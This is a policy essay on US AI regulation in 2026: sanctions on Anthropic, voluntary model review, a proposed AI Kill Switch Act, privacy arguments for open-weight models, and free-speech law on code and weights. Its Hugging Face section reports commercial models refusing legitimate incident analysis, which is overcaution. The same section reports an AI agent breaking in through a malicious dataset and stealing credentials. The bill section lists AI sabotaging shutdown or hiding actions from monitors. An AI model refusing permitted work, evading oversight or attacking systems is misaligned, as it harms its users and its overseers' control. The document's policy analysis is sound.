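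Both cases may continue. After the August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, and the request was still pending in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three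 major cases since 2018.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, EFF, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and others backed Anthropic in the California case in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). According to Noble and McSherry, the groups objected that officials were using national security to punish an uncooperative company. Their legal argument was about free speech, but it would also appeal to a group that distrusts discretionary regulation. If officials can punish a supplier for its opinions about surveillance, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet.

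The designation is weaker evidence against AI controls than the June letter, because it was a sanction against a supplier and everyone agrees that the Pentagon may choose which AI to buy. It matters mainly because it makes the suspicion of unequal treatment in June more plausible. It also shows that independent review can work, since Lin blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction long before her final ruling. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a report from the July hearing in the California case, describes a more specific remedy that Congress has considered, language in a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

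### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, whose voluntary review of new models was supposed to avoid this kind of compulsion. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers. They then have up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, to examine a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The public usually gets access only after those partners, so the total delay can be longer.

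The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Sacks had pushed for a voluntary scheme because he feared regulatory capture. The Commerce Department then required a licence under a different law. Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer who hears this might reasonably doubt that the process is optional.

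The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unavailable in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or even who had access to it. The think tank imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. No such case is known, but the public might not find out if one occurred.

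The framework may be worse than the June letter by the four marks. The standards are secret, nobody has to give reasons, and outsiders can't compare how officials treat different companies. Court review is also difficult, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge. Customers who have to wait for the model have even less to challenge in court.

The burden so far has been light, however. OpenAI waited only from 26 June to 8 July for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and such a short delay is worthwhile if the review catches a serious flaw. The civil-liberties objection is to the secrecy and the implied threat. The administration could remove much of that objection by publishing the framework and promising not to punish companies that decline to take part.

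### Whether a statute could bind the power

Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic said that it still supported such a power, provided the process was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein, who thought Lutnick's legal basis plausible, similarly argued that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the federal government means to switch frontier models on and off.

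This is a strong reply, because officials would keep their existing powers without a new statute. The Commerce Department stopped access to Fable 5 without an AI law. Someone who objects to arbitrary power therefore has a reason to support a law that replaces the private letter with something more predictable. Even Noble and McSherry accept that the cyber risks may eventually justify limited rules, as long as they are rational and even-handed. Coin Center would probably still object to the switch itself.

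The most developed proposal for a shutdown power is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would apply to commercial systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off a particular user, suspend access or shut a system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security found that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

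The bill does fairly well on known standards. It covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitoring system and pursuing a goal the developer did not intend also count as incidents. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because the government feared what attackers might do with the model and did not claim that the model had done anything yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that even the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

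But some of these triggers are very easy to meet. An agent that conceals a minor action from its monitor could count, even if it does no harm. If several companies have such incidents in the same year, the secretary can choose which of them to act against, because the bill doesn't require similar cases to be treated alike. The proportionality requirement would prevent some abuse, since a judge would probably reject a complete shutdown over a trivial lapse. It would do less to help a company that received a modest penalty while its rival received none.

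The bill requires the secretary to report each order to Congress and explain the finding behind it. This is a clear improvement on an unpublished letter, although the bill sets no deadline and does not require a public version. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. There are good commercial and security reasons for some secrecy, but the people who lose access might never learn why they lost it.

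A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so few companies would risk keeping a model online while they waited. The court is independent, but the bill lets only the company go there. A business customer in Legion LegalTech's position, or an individual whose account the government had told the company to suspend, would need another legal basis to sue.

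In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers' kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may use the switches, what they shut off and when that is justified. The bill is clearer about who may use them than about what they shut off or when. It also lacks the outside assessment Amodei wanted, since the secretary decides whether an incident has occurred.

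The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. If it does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### What a better statute would leave unsolved

Congress could fix several of these faults. It could require the government to publish the test results that justify a shutdown and to get an outside assessment, forbid retaliation, and let customers sue. It could also make orders expire unless a judge renewed them. If the limit had been 14 days, officials would have had to defend the June order in court by the 26th, the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners. A deadline like this would let the government act quickly in an emergency but require it to justify a longer ban.

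The standard for danger is the hardest to write. Another Just Security article compares AI review with drug approval, but notes that scientists can test a drug with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour varies with fine-tuning, how people use it and the systems it connects to. Experts still dispute how to measure many of the risks. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, they would soon be out of date, but leaving the tests to officials would restore some of the discretion the law was supposed to remove. Outside assessors would help, but they would need access to the models and some independence from both the developers and the government.

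Judges may also defer to officials on national security. According to Anthropic's petition, the 2018 purchasing law already required notice and a chance to respond, and the company says that Hegseth skipped both. The D.C. Circuit ruled for him anyway. Readers who agree with the majority will think the court was right to leave a military judgement to the military, but the decision also shows that judicial review may not restrain officials by itself. Congress can ask judges to examine the evidence more closely and can require the government to show them classified material in private, but it cannot guarantee that they will be sceptical.

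Informal pressure is even harder to control. A company that wants government contracts or fast approval for its next model may agree to a request that officials have no statutory power to enforce. Congress could require officials to disclose every request to delay or limit a release, which would make favouritism easier to spot, but it would have much more trouble stopping companies from guessing what officials want and doing it without being asked.

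## Where privacy and dissent still figure in the case against AI controls

Some opponents of AI controls still argue much as Zimmermann did when he gave away PGP. They want dissidents to be able to run AI models on their own machines, where no company or government can see what they ask. The fullest version comes from Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a group that supports activists living under authoritarian governments. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a woman in Iran, India or Thailand who has to plan a protest before dawn with only an AI assistant to help her. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

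1. Activists need AI to stand up to governments that already use it against them.
2. The companies that run closed models can read what activists ask.
3. Governments can demand those records, and spies or rogue employees can steal them.
4. Only a model running on the activist's own machine avoids this.
5. Limits on open-weight models therefore harm dissidents.

Putting privacy first has become unusual. According to a summary of the debate in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. In Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), the digital-rights group Access Now defends openness as a way to give people more agency over AI.

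### What activists do with AI

HRF has trained dozens of activists to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (July 2026), Gladstein says that work that once took weeks or months now takes minutes or hours, and costs ten or a hundred dollars instead of thousands. Activists have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. Farida Nabourema, from Togo, made a virtual museum about the country's only democratically elected president, who was assassinated in 1963.

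This is an organisation's account of its own programme, with no independent measure of the results. "Need" is also a strong word, since people organised protests long before 2026. But small groups with more ideas than staff plainly benefit from these tools, and others besides HRF think so. Hendrix (2026) reports in *'Technology Freedom Cooperative' To Build Infrastructure for Human Rights and Justice Groups* that a coalition launched the cooperative in August to help nonprofits protect evidence and "build independent capacity to work with large language models". One of its members is Patrick Ball, who taught the Guatemalan groups to use PGP.

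Much of this work doesn't require secrecy. A virtual museum is meant for the public, so its maker loses little if an AI company sees the drafts. But a protest plan or a list of witnesses needs to stay private. Gladstein seems to accept this distinction, because in a June post on the social network Nostr he wrote that HRF lets dissidents try agents running on closed models for "harmless or fun projects". His argument is about activists' sensitive work, which could send someone to prison.

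### Who can read the queries

Providers can read what their users type. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister and with editing reports on other covert operations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the company saw signs of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

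That case supports Gladstein's second premise but complicates his conclusion. OpenAI exposed a campaign against dissidents because it could read a user's queries, which it could not have done if the user had run a downloaded model. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that AI companies should do more to stop repressive governments from using American technology against people abroad. Dissidents therefore benefit from private AI for themselves and supervised AI for the police who pursue them, but published weights are available to both groups.

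Government demands for records are still uncommon, but they are rising quickly. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026, an elevenfold increase in eighteen months. OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests in late 2025, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic reported no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received two for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. These totals leave out secret national-security demands, which OpenAI may report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.

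Gladstein goes further and says the big AI companies comply with governments to stay in business in some countries. He cites OpenAI's reports, but they don't establish this because the company doesn't break its figures down by country. Under OpenAI's policy, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations. A foreign government's order may be enough if it is legally binding in that country and consistent with American law and international human-rights norms. Otherwise the request must go through a treaty or a similar channel. The company normally notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice.

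A prosecutor in Tehran would probably be refused under these rules. One in Delhi or Bangkok might have more success, though OpenAI would have to judge whether the order respected human rights. The third premise is true, but we can learn little about dictatorships from the published figures. The figures also can't include thefts, which an activist hiding from a foreign intelligence service may have more reason to fear. And a company can rewrite its policy, which is why Zimmermann didn't want privacy to depend on rules alone.

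### Private cloud services and local models

The fourth premise is too strong, as the Human Rights Foundation's own advice shows. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) recommends three ways to use AI more privately, beginning with the weakest.

A proxy is a service that passes on many people's queries together, so that the AI company doesn't know who sent which. Some proxies accept Bitcoin and don't ask for a name. But the company still sees the text, so if a query includes a protest plan that mentions the organisers, the company can learn who they are, no matter who paid for the query.

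A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware. The user's device encrypts the query, and only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then runs the model and encrypts the answer. If the hardware and software work as designed, the server's owners cannot read the query or the answer. HRF's partner Finite offers a "private" mode of this kind, and Gladstein wrote in June that graduates of HRF's training camps were using it. The protection was incomplete because the software that directs the agent still ran outside the enclave.

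Local use is the most private of the three because the queries never leave the user's machine, but it limits the user to models that fit in the machine's memory. A model compressed to four bits per weight needs roughly half a gigabyte of memory per billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights and needs about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion and needs about 370 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to Stanford HAI (2026), needs about 1,400 gigabytes.

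Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need." This is a serious limitation because many activists own nothing better than a phone. People with computers have better prospects. Willison (2026) was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop by November, and Meta has released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that HRF describes as built to power private agents on a Mac or PC. In June, HRF and Finite were running a model on about $4,500 of equipment that could serve a dozen people. Gladstein found it extremely useful for research, though he wrote that local AI had been "mostly a joke" three months earlier.

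Even a capable local model gives an activist only partial protection. If police seize her laptop, they can read the stored conversations unless she has encrypted the disk. An agent that books travel or writes to supporters leaves records with the airline and the email provider. The model may also have been shaped by a government she distrusts, since most of the best open models are Chinese. HRF has itself noted the risk of relying on a model from a company under an authoritarian regime. Running the model at home keeps her queries private but does not correct slanted or censored answers.

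Activists can therefore avoid exposure without running a model locally, but this supports Gladstein's argument more than it weakens it. HRF noted in December 2025 that enclave services worked only with open models. A closed developer could in principle put its own model in an enclave, and Gladstein hopes that companies such as Apple and Google will offer something similar. Until such services are widely available, activists who want privacy depend on open weights whether they run the model themselves or rent a server. Gladstein's argument would be better if its fourth premise stated this dependence on open weights.

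How much a limit on open weights would hurt dissidents depends on what it covers. A rule that stopped only the release of the largest models would leave Qwen 3.8 27B on people's laptops. It would do more damage to enclave services, which can run models too big for any laptop. For many dissidents, domestic law is the more pressing threat. Russia's digital ministry has proposed rules that could restrict or ban foreign AI models, according to HRF. A downloaded model would be valuable there because it works offline and no provider can cut it off.

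### Five controls and key escrow

Key escrow gave the government a copy of the key to everyone's conversations. Most AI controls collect much less information about users, and some collect none.

| Control | Information it requires | Who would hold it | Access to private content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | A key for every user | Two government agencies | Yes, once agents intercept a call and obtain the key |
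| Ban on possessing weights | Evidence of what is on people's computers | Police, and perhaps websites that host models | Yes, during a search |
| Limit on releasing the most capable weights | Test results from developers | A regulator | No |
| Identity checks for powerful models | Names, nationalities and perhaps identity documents | The AI company or a contractor | Not needed for the check, but the provider can usually read queries anyway |
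| Customer checks by cloud providers | Names, addresses and payment details | The cloud company | Not needed for the check |
| Location checks on chips | A chip's identity and rough location | The chipmaker, exporter or a government | No |

A ban on possessing model weights is the AI control that most resembles those fought over in the crypto wars. Weights are an ordinary computer file, so officials could find them only by searching disks, watching downloads or asking websites who had downloaded what. Someone could defeat a search by encrypting the disk, which would give the police a new reason to want limits on encryption. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. Serious enforcement would expose the private files of people who had done nothing except keep a copy of a model. A rule against releasing weights is much easier to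 enforce without searching anybody's home.

A limit on releasing models applies to developers. A regulator would test a model before publication and would have no reason to know who used it afterwards. The harm to privacy is indirect, because people who want the strongest models have to use services that can read their queries. Unlike key escrow, which took away the security of a conversation, a release limit leaves people with the private tools they have but denies them better ones. That is a real loss for an activist who needs a large model, though it is hard to call it surveillance.

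Gladstein expects governments to push the best models behind identity checks until only a few trusted people and institutions can use them. The June 2026 order gives companies a reason to collect personal details, because Anthropic could not apply it to foreigners alone. A company that expects a second order might start asking all its customers for passports.

The check removes the anonymity that proxies offer, though it does not itself reveal what anyone asks. Governments most often request information such as names, email addresses and payment records. OpenAI received 620 such requests in the first half of 2026, more than four times as many as for conversations. Once a company has a verified name and a readable log, one warrant can connect the two. In that respect an identity check on a closed service resembles escrow, because a third party holds sensitive information about everybody in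 case the police later want some of it. The store of identity documents would also attract thieves, as a store of keys would have done. But a company could limit the checks to a few dangerous capabilities and delete the documents afterwards, whereas an escrow agency had to keep the keys for the scheme to work.

Checks by cloud companies cover people who rent computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and record their names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The companies could not have told which customers were foreign without asking Americans too. The rule on remote access to chips that took effect in November 2026 creates a similar incentive to question every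 customer, because a provider has to know where its customers are headquartered.

None of this requires a cloud company to read a customer's files, because it can see how much computing power someone rents without looking at what the machines are doing. The people at risk are those who need to keep their identities secret, such as an exiled human-rights group that rents a server to run an open model and doesn't want its government to know it exists. A high threshold would spare most of them, since running a model for a dozen activists takes far less computing power than training a new one.

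Location checks are the least intrusive, at least as supporters describe them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. One method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer.

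The server can identify which chip replied and roughly where it is, which reveals very little about a person if the chip sits in a data centre with thousands of others. It would reveal more if Congress extended the checks to chips in home computers. The greater worry is what officials might add later, such as a command to disable a chip or reports on how people use it. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, invoked the Clipper chip in August 2025 when he argued against building back doors and kill switches into hardware. The comparison fits those features, but a chip that only proves its location does not let anyone read a message.

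Much of the current privacy debate about AI is not about these controls. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, testifying to a House subcommittee in June 2026, asked for safeguards on the government's own use of AI. Repealing every limit on building or sharing models would not affect that use.

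### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-known case for having one's own model comes from Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. In July 2026 an AI agent entered the company's systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events, which staff wanted to analyse with AI to work out what had been taken.

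Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable refused much of this work, according to Fortune (2026). Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. The staff ran GLM 5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company's systems.

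A provider can evidently fail a customer in an emergency without meaning any harm. Hugging Face had broken no rule, and a week-long appeal would have been useless. It also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to dissent, since sending live credentials to another company during a break-in creates a further risk. Hugging Face advises other defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

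Coin Center compares the refusals to the Clipper chip, which would have weakened the products that law-abiding people bought while criminals used something else. The comparison captures the unfairness to defenders, but no government had told Anthropic to block this work. The case is therefore evidence about depending on a provider, and it counts against AI controls only where they would take away the alternative. Even then, Hugging Face could still have done the work, but more slowly. It also escaped its dependence on one provider partly by depending on another, a Chinese company that published the model it needed but may not publish the next one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face had tried American models.

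An activist with a laptop also could not have done the same, because GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, as Forkast notes, and Hugging Face had the servers and engineers to run it. A closed provider could also have solved the problem by approving security teams in advance, though the teams would have had to pass an identity check. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." The intruder turned out to be running on OpenAI's closed models, so the case doesn't show how much damage attackers could do with GLM 5.2.

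## Free-speech law, from source code to model weights

An American court will block an AI control only if the control breaks the law or infringes somebody's rights. In court, opponents rely mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Cryptographers used it in the 1990s to challenge export rules on encryption, and some opponents of AI controls want judges to protect model weights on the same grounds.

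### Bernstein's four pages of code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations and in two short programs, and later added instructions in English. When he asked whether he could publish them, the State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to publish any of it. The department did not concede that the paper was exempt until June 1995, after he had sued.

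Snuffle's code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function, a routine that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length string. The government restricted encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it.

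The case began as *Bernstein v. Department of State* and changed its name as responsibility for the export rules moved between departments. In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she soon suspended her order while the government appealed. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges agreed with her that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks speech before publication or requires a license for it, and American courts distrust such rules more than any other limit on speech.

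Judge Betty Fletcher first had to decide whether code was expression. She considered only source code, the version of a program that people write and read, which must be translated into object code before a computer can run it. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to convey exact ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that source code also controls a machine. Fletcher replied that this was not enough to remove constitutional protection, because computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that would not justify letting the government license speech.

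She then found the scheme's procedures inadequate. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a test she considered little better than no standard. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring an application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

Fletcher did not need to find that officials had abused this discretion. She relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks, which held that unlimited discretion over speech intimidates people into censoring themselves even if officials never misuse it. Because the official's power is itself the injury, a person can challenge such a scheme without applying for a licence. This is the closest American constitutional law comes to Pettit's idea of domination.

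Lawyers can borrow Fletcher's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew her opinion on 30 September, in a short order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules the following January, and the larger panel never ruled. The opinion was also narrow, since Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive and did not rule on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought even source code was mainly a tool, because most people who want encryption code want to encrypt something rather than read the code.

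### What code expresses and what it does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but told him that an electronic copy might need a licence. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one still stands. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They said that courts should consider what a program does when deciding how much regulation to allow, and sent the case back for a lower court to review the rules, which had been relaxed.

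How much regulation a court allows depends on the level of scrutiny it applies:

- If a law restricts speech because of its message, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available, and few laws survive this.
- If a law has some other target and restricts speech only incidentally, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government needs a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Sixth Circuit added that it must show that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them.
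- If a law does not restrict speech at all, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine. Film studios had sued him for posting DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The judges agreed that DeCSS could convey information to a programmer, but they upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted what the program did. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would not become a restriction on speech just because some of the keys had slogans on them.

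Corley's lawyers argued that code was no different from a recipe. The judges disagreed, because a recipe does nothing until a cook understands and follows it, whereas code can run at the click of a mouse. They also worried that DeCSS could spread around the world before anyone could stop it. Both points apply at least as strongly to a file of model weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Civil-society groups warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. In April 2024, Rozenshtein (2024) replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the old cases did not support this claim. He argued that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use ordinary language, so that its expressive role outweighs its practical one. People generally send each other weights so that a computer can run the model,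 not to express ideas. Someone who knows a little programming can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at its weights.

Someone who thinks weights are speech could answer that studying them is the best way to learn how a model works. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's response to a similar argument in Junger's case. Kerr argued that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech, because otherwise nearly every object would be speech about itself.

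The argument that weights aren't speech because people can't read them is weaker than the argument based on how people use them. The judges in *Corley* thought that a novel written in ones and zeros would be as protected as one in English, however few people could read it. Researchers also use other software to extract information from weights. But nearly everyone who downloads weights wants to run them, rather than read them as they would a novel. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a limit on dangerous weights targets what they do, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code.

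Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to strict scrutiny. Rozenshtein's position looks stronger under the existing cases, but it would not justify every limit on weights. Judges would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law banning models that criticise the president, whatever they thought of weights in general, because it would target ideas. A law banning models that can write working malware would instead target a function.

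Rozenshtein also allows an exception for someone who publishes weights as a protest against regulation, although the government could still restrict this for an important reason unrelated to the protest. More significantly, he accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, by analogy with video games, whose sale the government could not ban. He thinks this right seldom extends to the weights, because most people use closed models or access a model through the cloud.

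This reply holds only if a closed model is a good substitute, which critics of concentrated power deny. A closed model does not help an activist who needs to keep her queries private or a company whose provider refuses to analyse an attack. The reply is also less convincing now than it was in 2024, because many software developers have adopted open models. A user who needs local access for her own writing or research might have a better claim than the developer who published the weights.

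Noble and McSherry go much further. Writing for EFF, which represented Bernstein, they argue that restrictions on access to AI models raise "the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the old restrictions on encryption. They think freedom of expression requires access to the best tools, and that export controls are especially easy to abuse. The comparison works well as a criticism of official discretion, because the standard Fletcher rejected was about as vague as the one behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It is weaker as a statement of the law, because the slogan "code is speech" leaves out the government's power to regulate what code does, which the judges in both *Junger* and *Corley* recognised.

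### Speech safeguards without an answer

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections regardless. Legislators would then not have to guess how the courts will rule, and developers would get fair procedures even if the courts decided that weights are not speech.

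Fletcher's opinion shows what such protections might involve. She used a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that test, a licensing authority may hold up publication only for a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the authority must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. Judges disagree about whether the authority always has to go to court first, and Fletcher did not need to settle the question. If the full *Freedman* test applied to AI, a ban would lapse unless the government persuaded a judge to continue it, whereas an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act stays in force unless the company successfully challenges it.

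Weights are a harder case than films because if a regulator misses a deadline and a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies. A court can still order cinemas to stop showing a film that opened after a censor missed a deadline. Congress could allow more time for testing the most capable models, but a long deadline would bring back the indefinite delay that Fletcher objected to. A fixed period that only a judge can extend seems a reasonable compromise.

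### A paper, a file and a subscription

If the government required a researcher to get a licence before publishing a much cheaper way to train powerful models, she would very likely win a First Amendment challenge. Rozenshtein himself accepts that the First Amendment protects academic research, and Fletcher thought plain-English instructions had an even stronger claim to protection than source code. To stop the paper on national-security grounds, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, so the standard can be met. But any damage from a paper that helps laboratories train models more cheaply would probably come slowly and through other people's choices.

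Suppose she uses the method to train a model and wants to publish the weights. If a court follows Rozenshtein, she would usually have no free-speech claim and could argue only that the regulator exceeded its powers or treated her unfairly. If the court treats weights as a mixture of speech and function, as the *Corley* court treated DeCSS, the government would need evidence of a real danger. She could still lose if tests showed that the model gave amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. She would have a better chance if the government could only speculate about the danger, or if a foreign laboratory had already published an equally capable model.

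The law thus protects the paper more than the file, although the paper might be more dangerous because it could help every laboratory in the world build better models, while the file spreads only one. Free-speech law gives people more protection for explaining something than for handing over a working tool, and has never ranked information simply by how dangerous it is.

Finally, the government might order a company that sells access to a running model to cut off a customer. The customer never receives the weights, so how she uses the model matters more than whether the weights are speech. Salib, a legal scholar, argues that a model's answers are not the speech of anyone the First Amendment protects, but that the amendment gives weaker protection to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the answers are speech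 and that letting the government choose which ones people may receive would be worse than protecting them. On either view, a customer who uses the model to write political essays has a First Amendment claim.

A customer who has the model trade currencies automatically has a much weaker free-speech claim. The judges in *Corley* discussed an earlier case about trading software whose sellers told customers to follow its commands "mechanically". In that case, the same court had held that the government could require the sellers to register because the commands were meant to bypass the customer's mind. Many AI agents now act without anybody reading their output, so as people use models for more tasks, a smaller share of that use may count as speech.

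Courts are only beginning to decide such questions. *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes an appeal over a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. The law imposes liability regardless of intent, and the appeal may settle what an AI company must know before a court can hold it liable.

The provider may also have rights. In the Anthropic litigation, the brief by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF and other groups compared Anthropic's decisions about what Claude will refuse to a newspaper's choice of articles. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests a further argument based on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a designer to create wedding websites whose message she rejected.

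These arguments would help a company resist government pressure, but they could also strengthen its power over its customers. If a model's refusals are the company's own speech, a law requiring a dominant provider to answer every lawful request might be unconstitutional. People who fear the government would welcome that result, but it would remove one of the main ways to restrain the company.

### Punishment for speaking out

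A retaliation claim avoids most of these difficulties. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, Anthropic had to prove three things after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk: that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had acted against it because of that speech, and that the action would have deterred an ordinary person from speaking again. If a mayor closed a bakery because its owner had criticised him, the owner could sue without showing that baking is a form of speech. Likewise, Anthropic's claim didn't require model weights to be speech.

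In their brief, FIRE, EFF and other groups treated both Claude's design and Anthropic's public statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons as protected speech, but the statements alone would support a claim. They argued that the court did not have to guess the government's motive, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked the company's "ideological whims" and promised to find "a more patriotic service."

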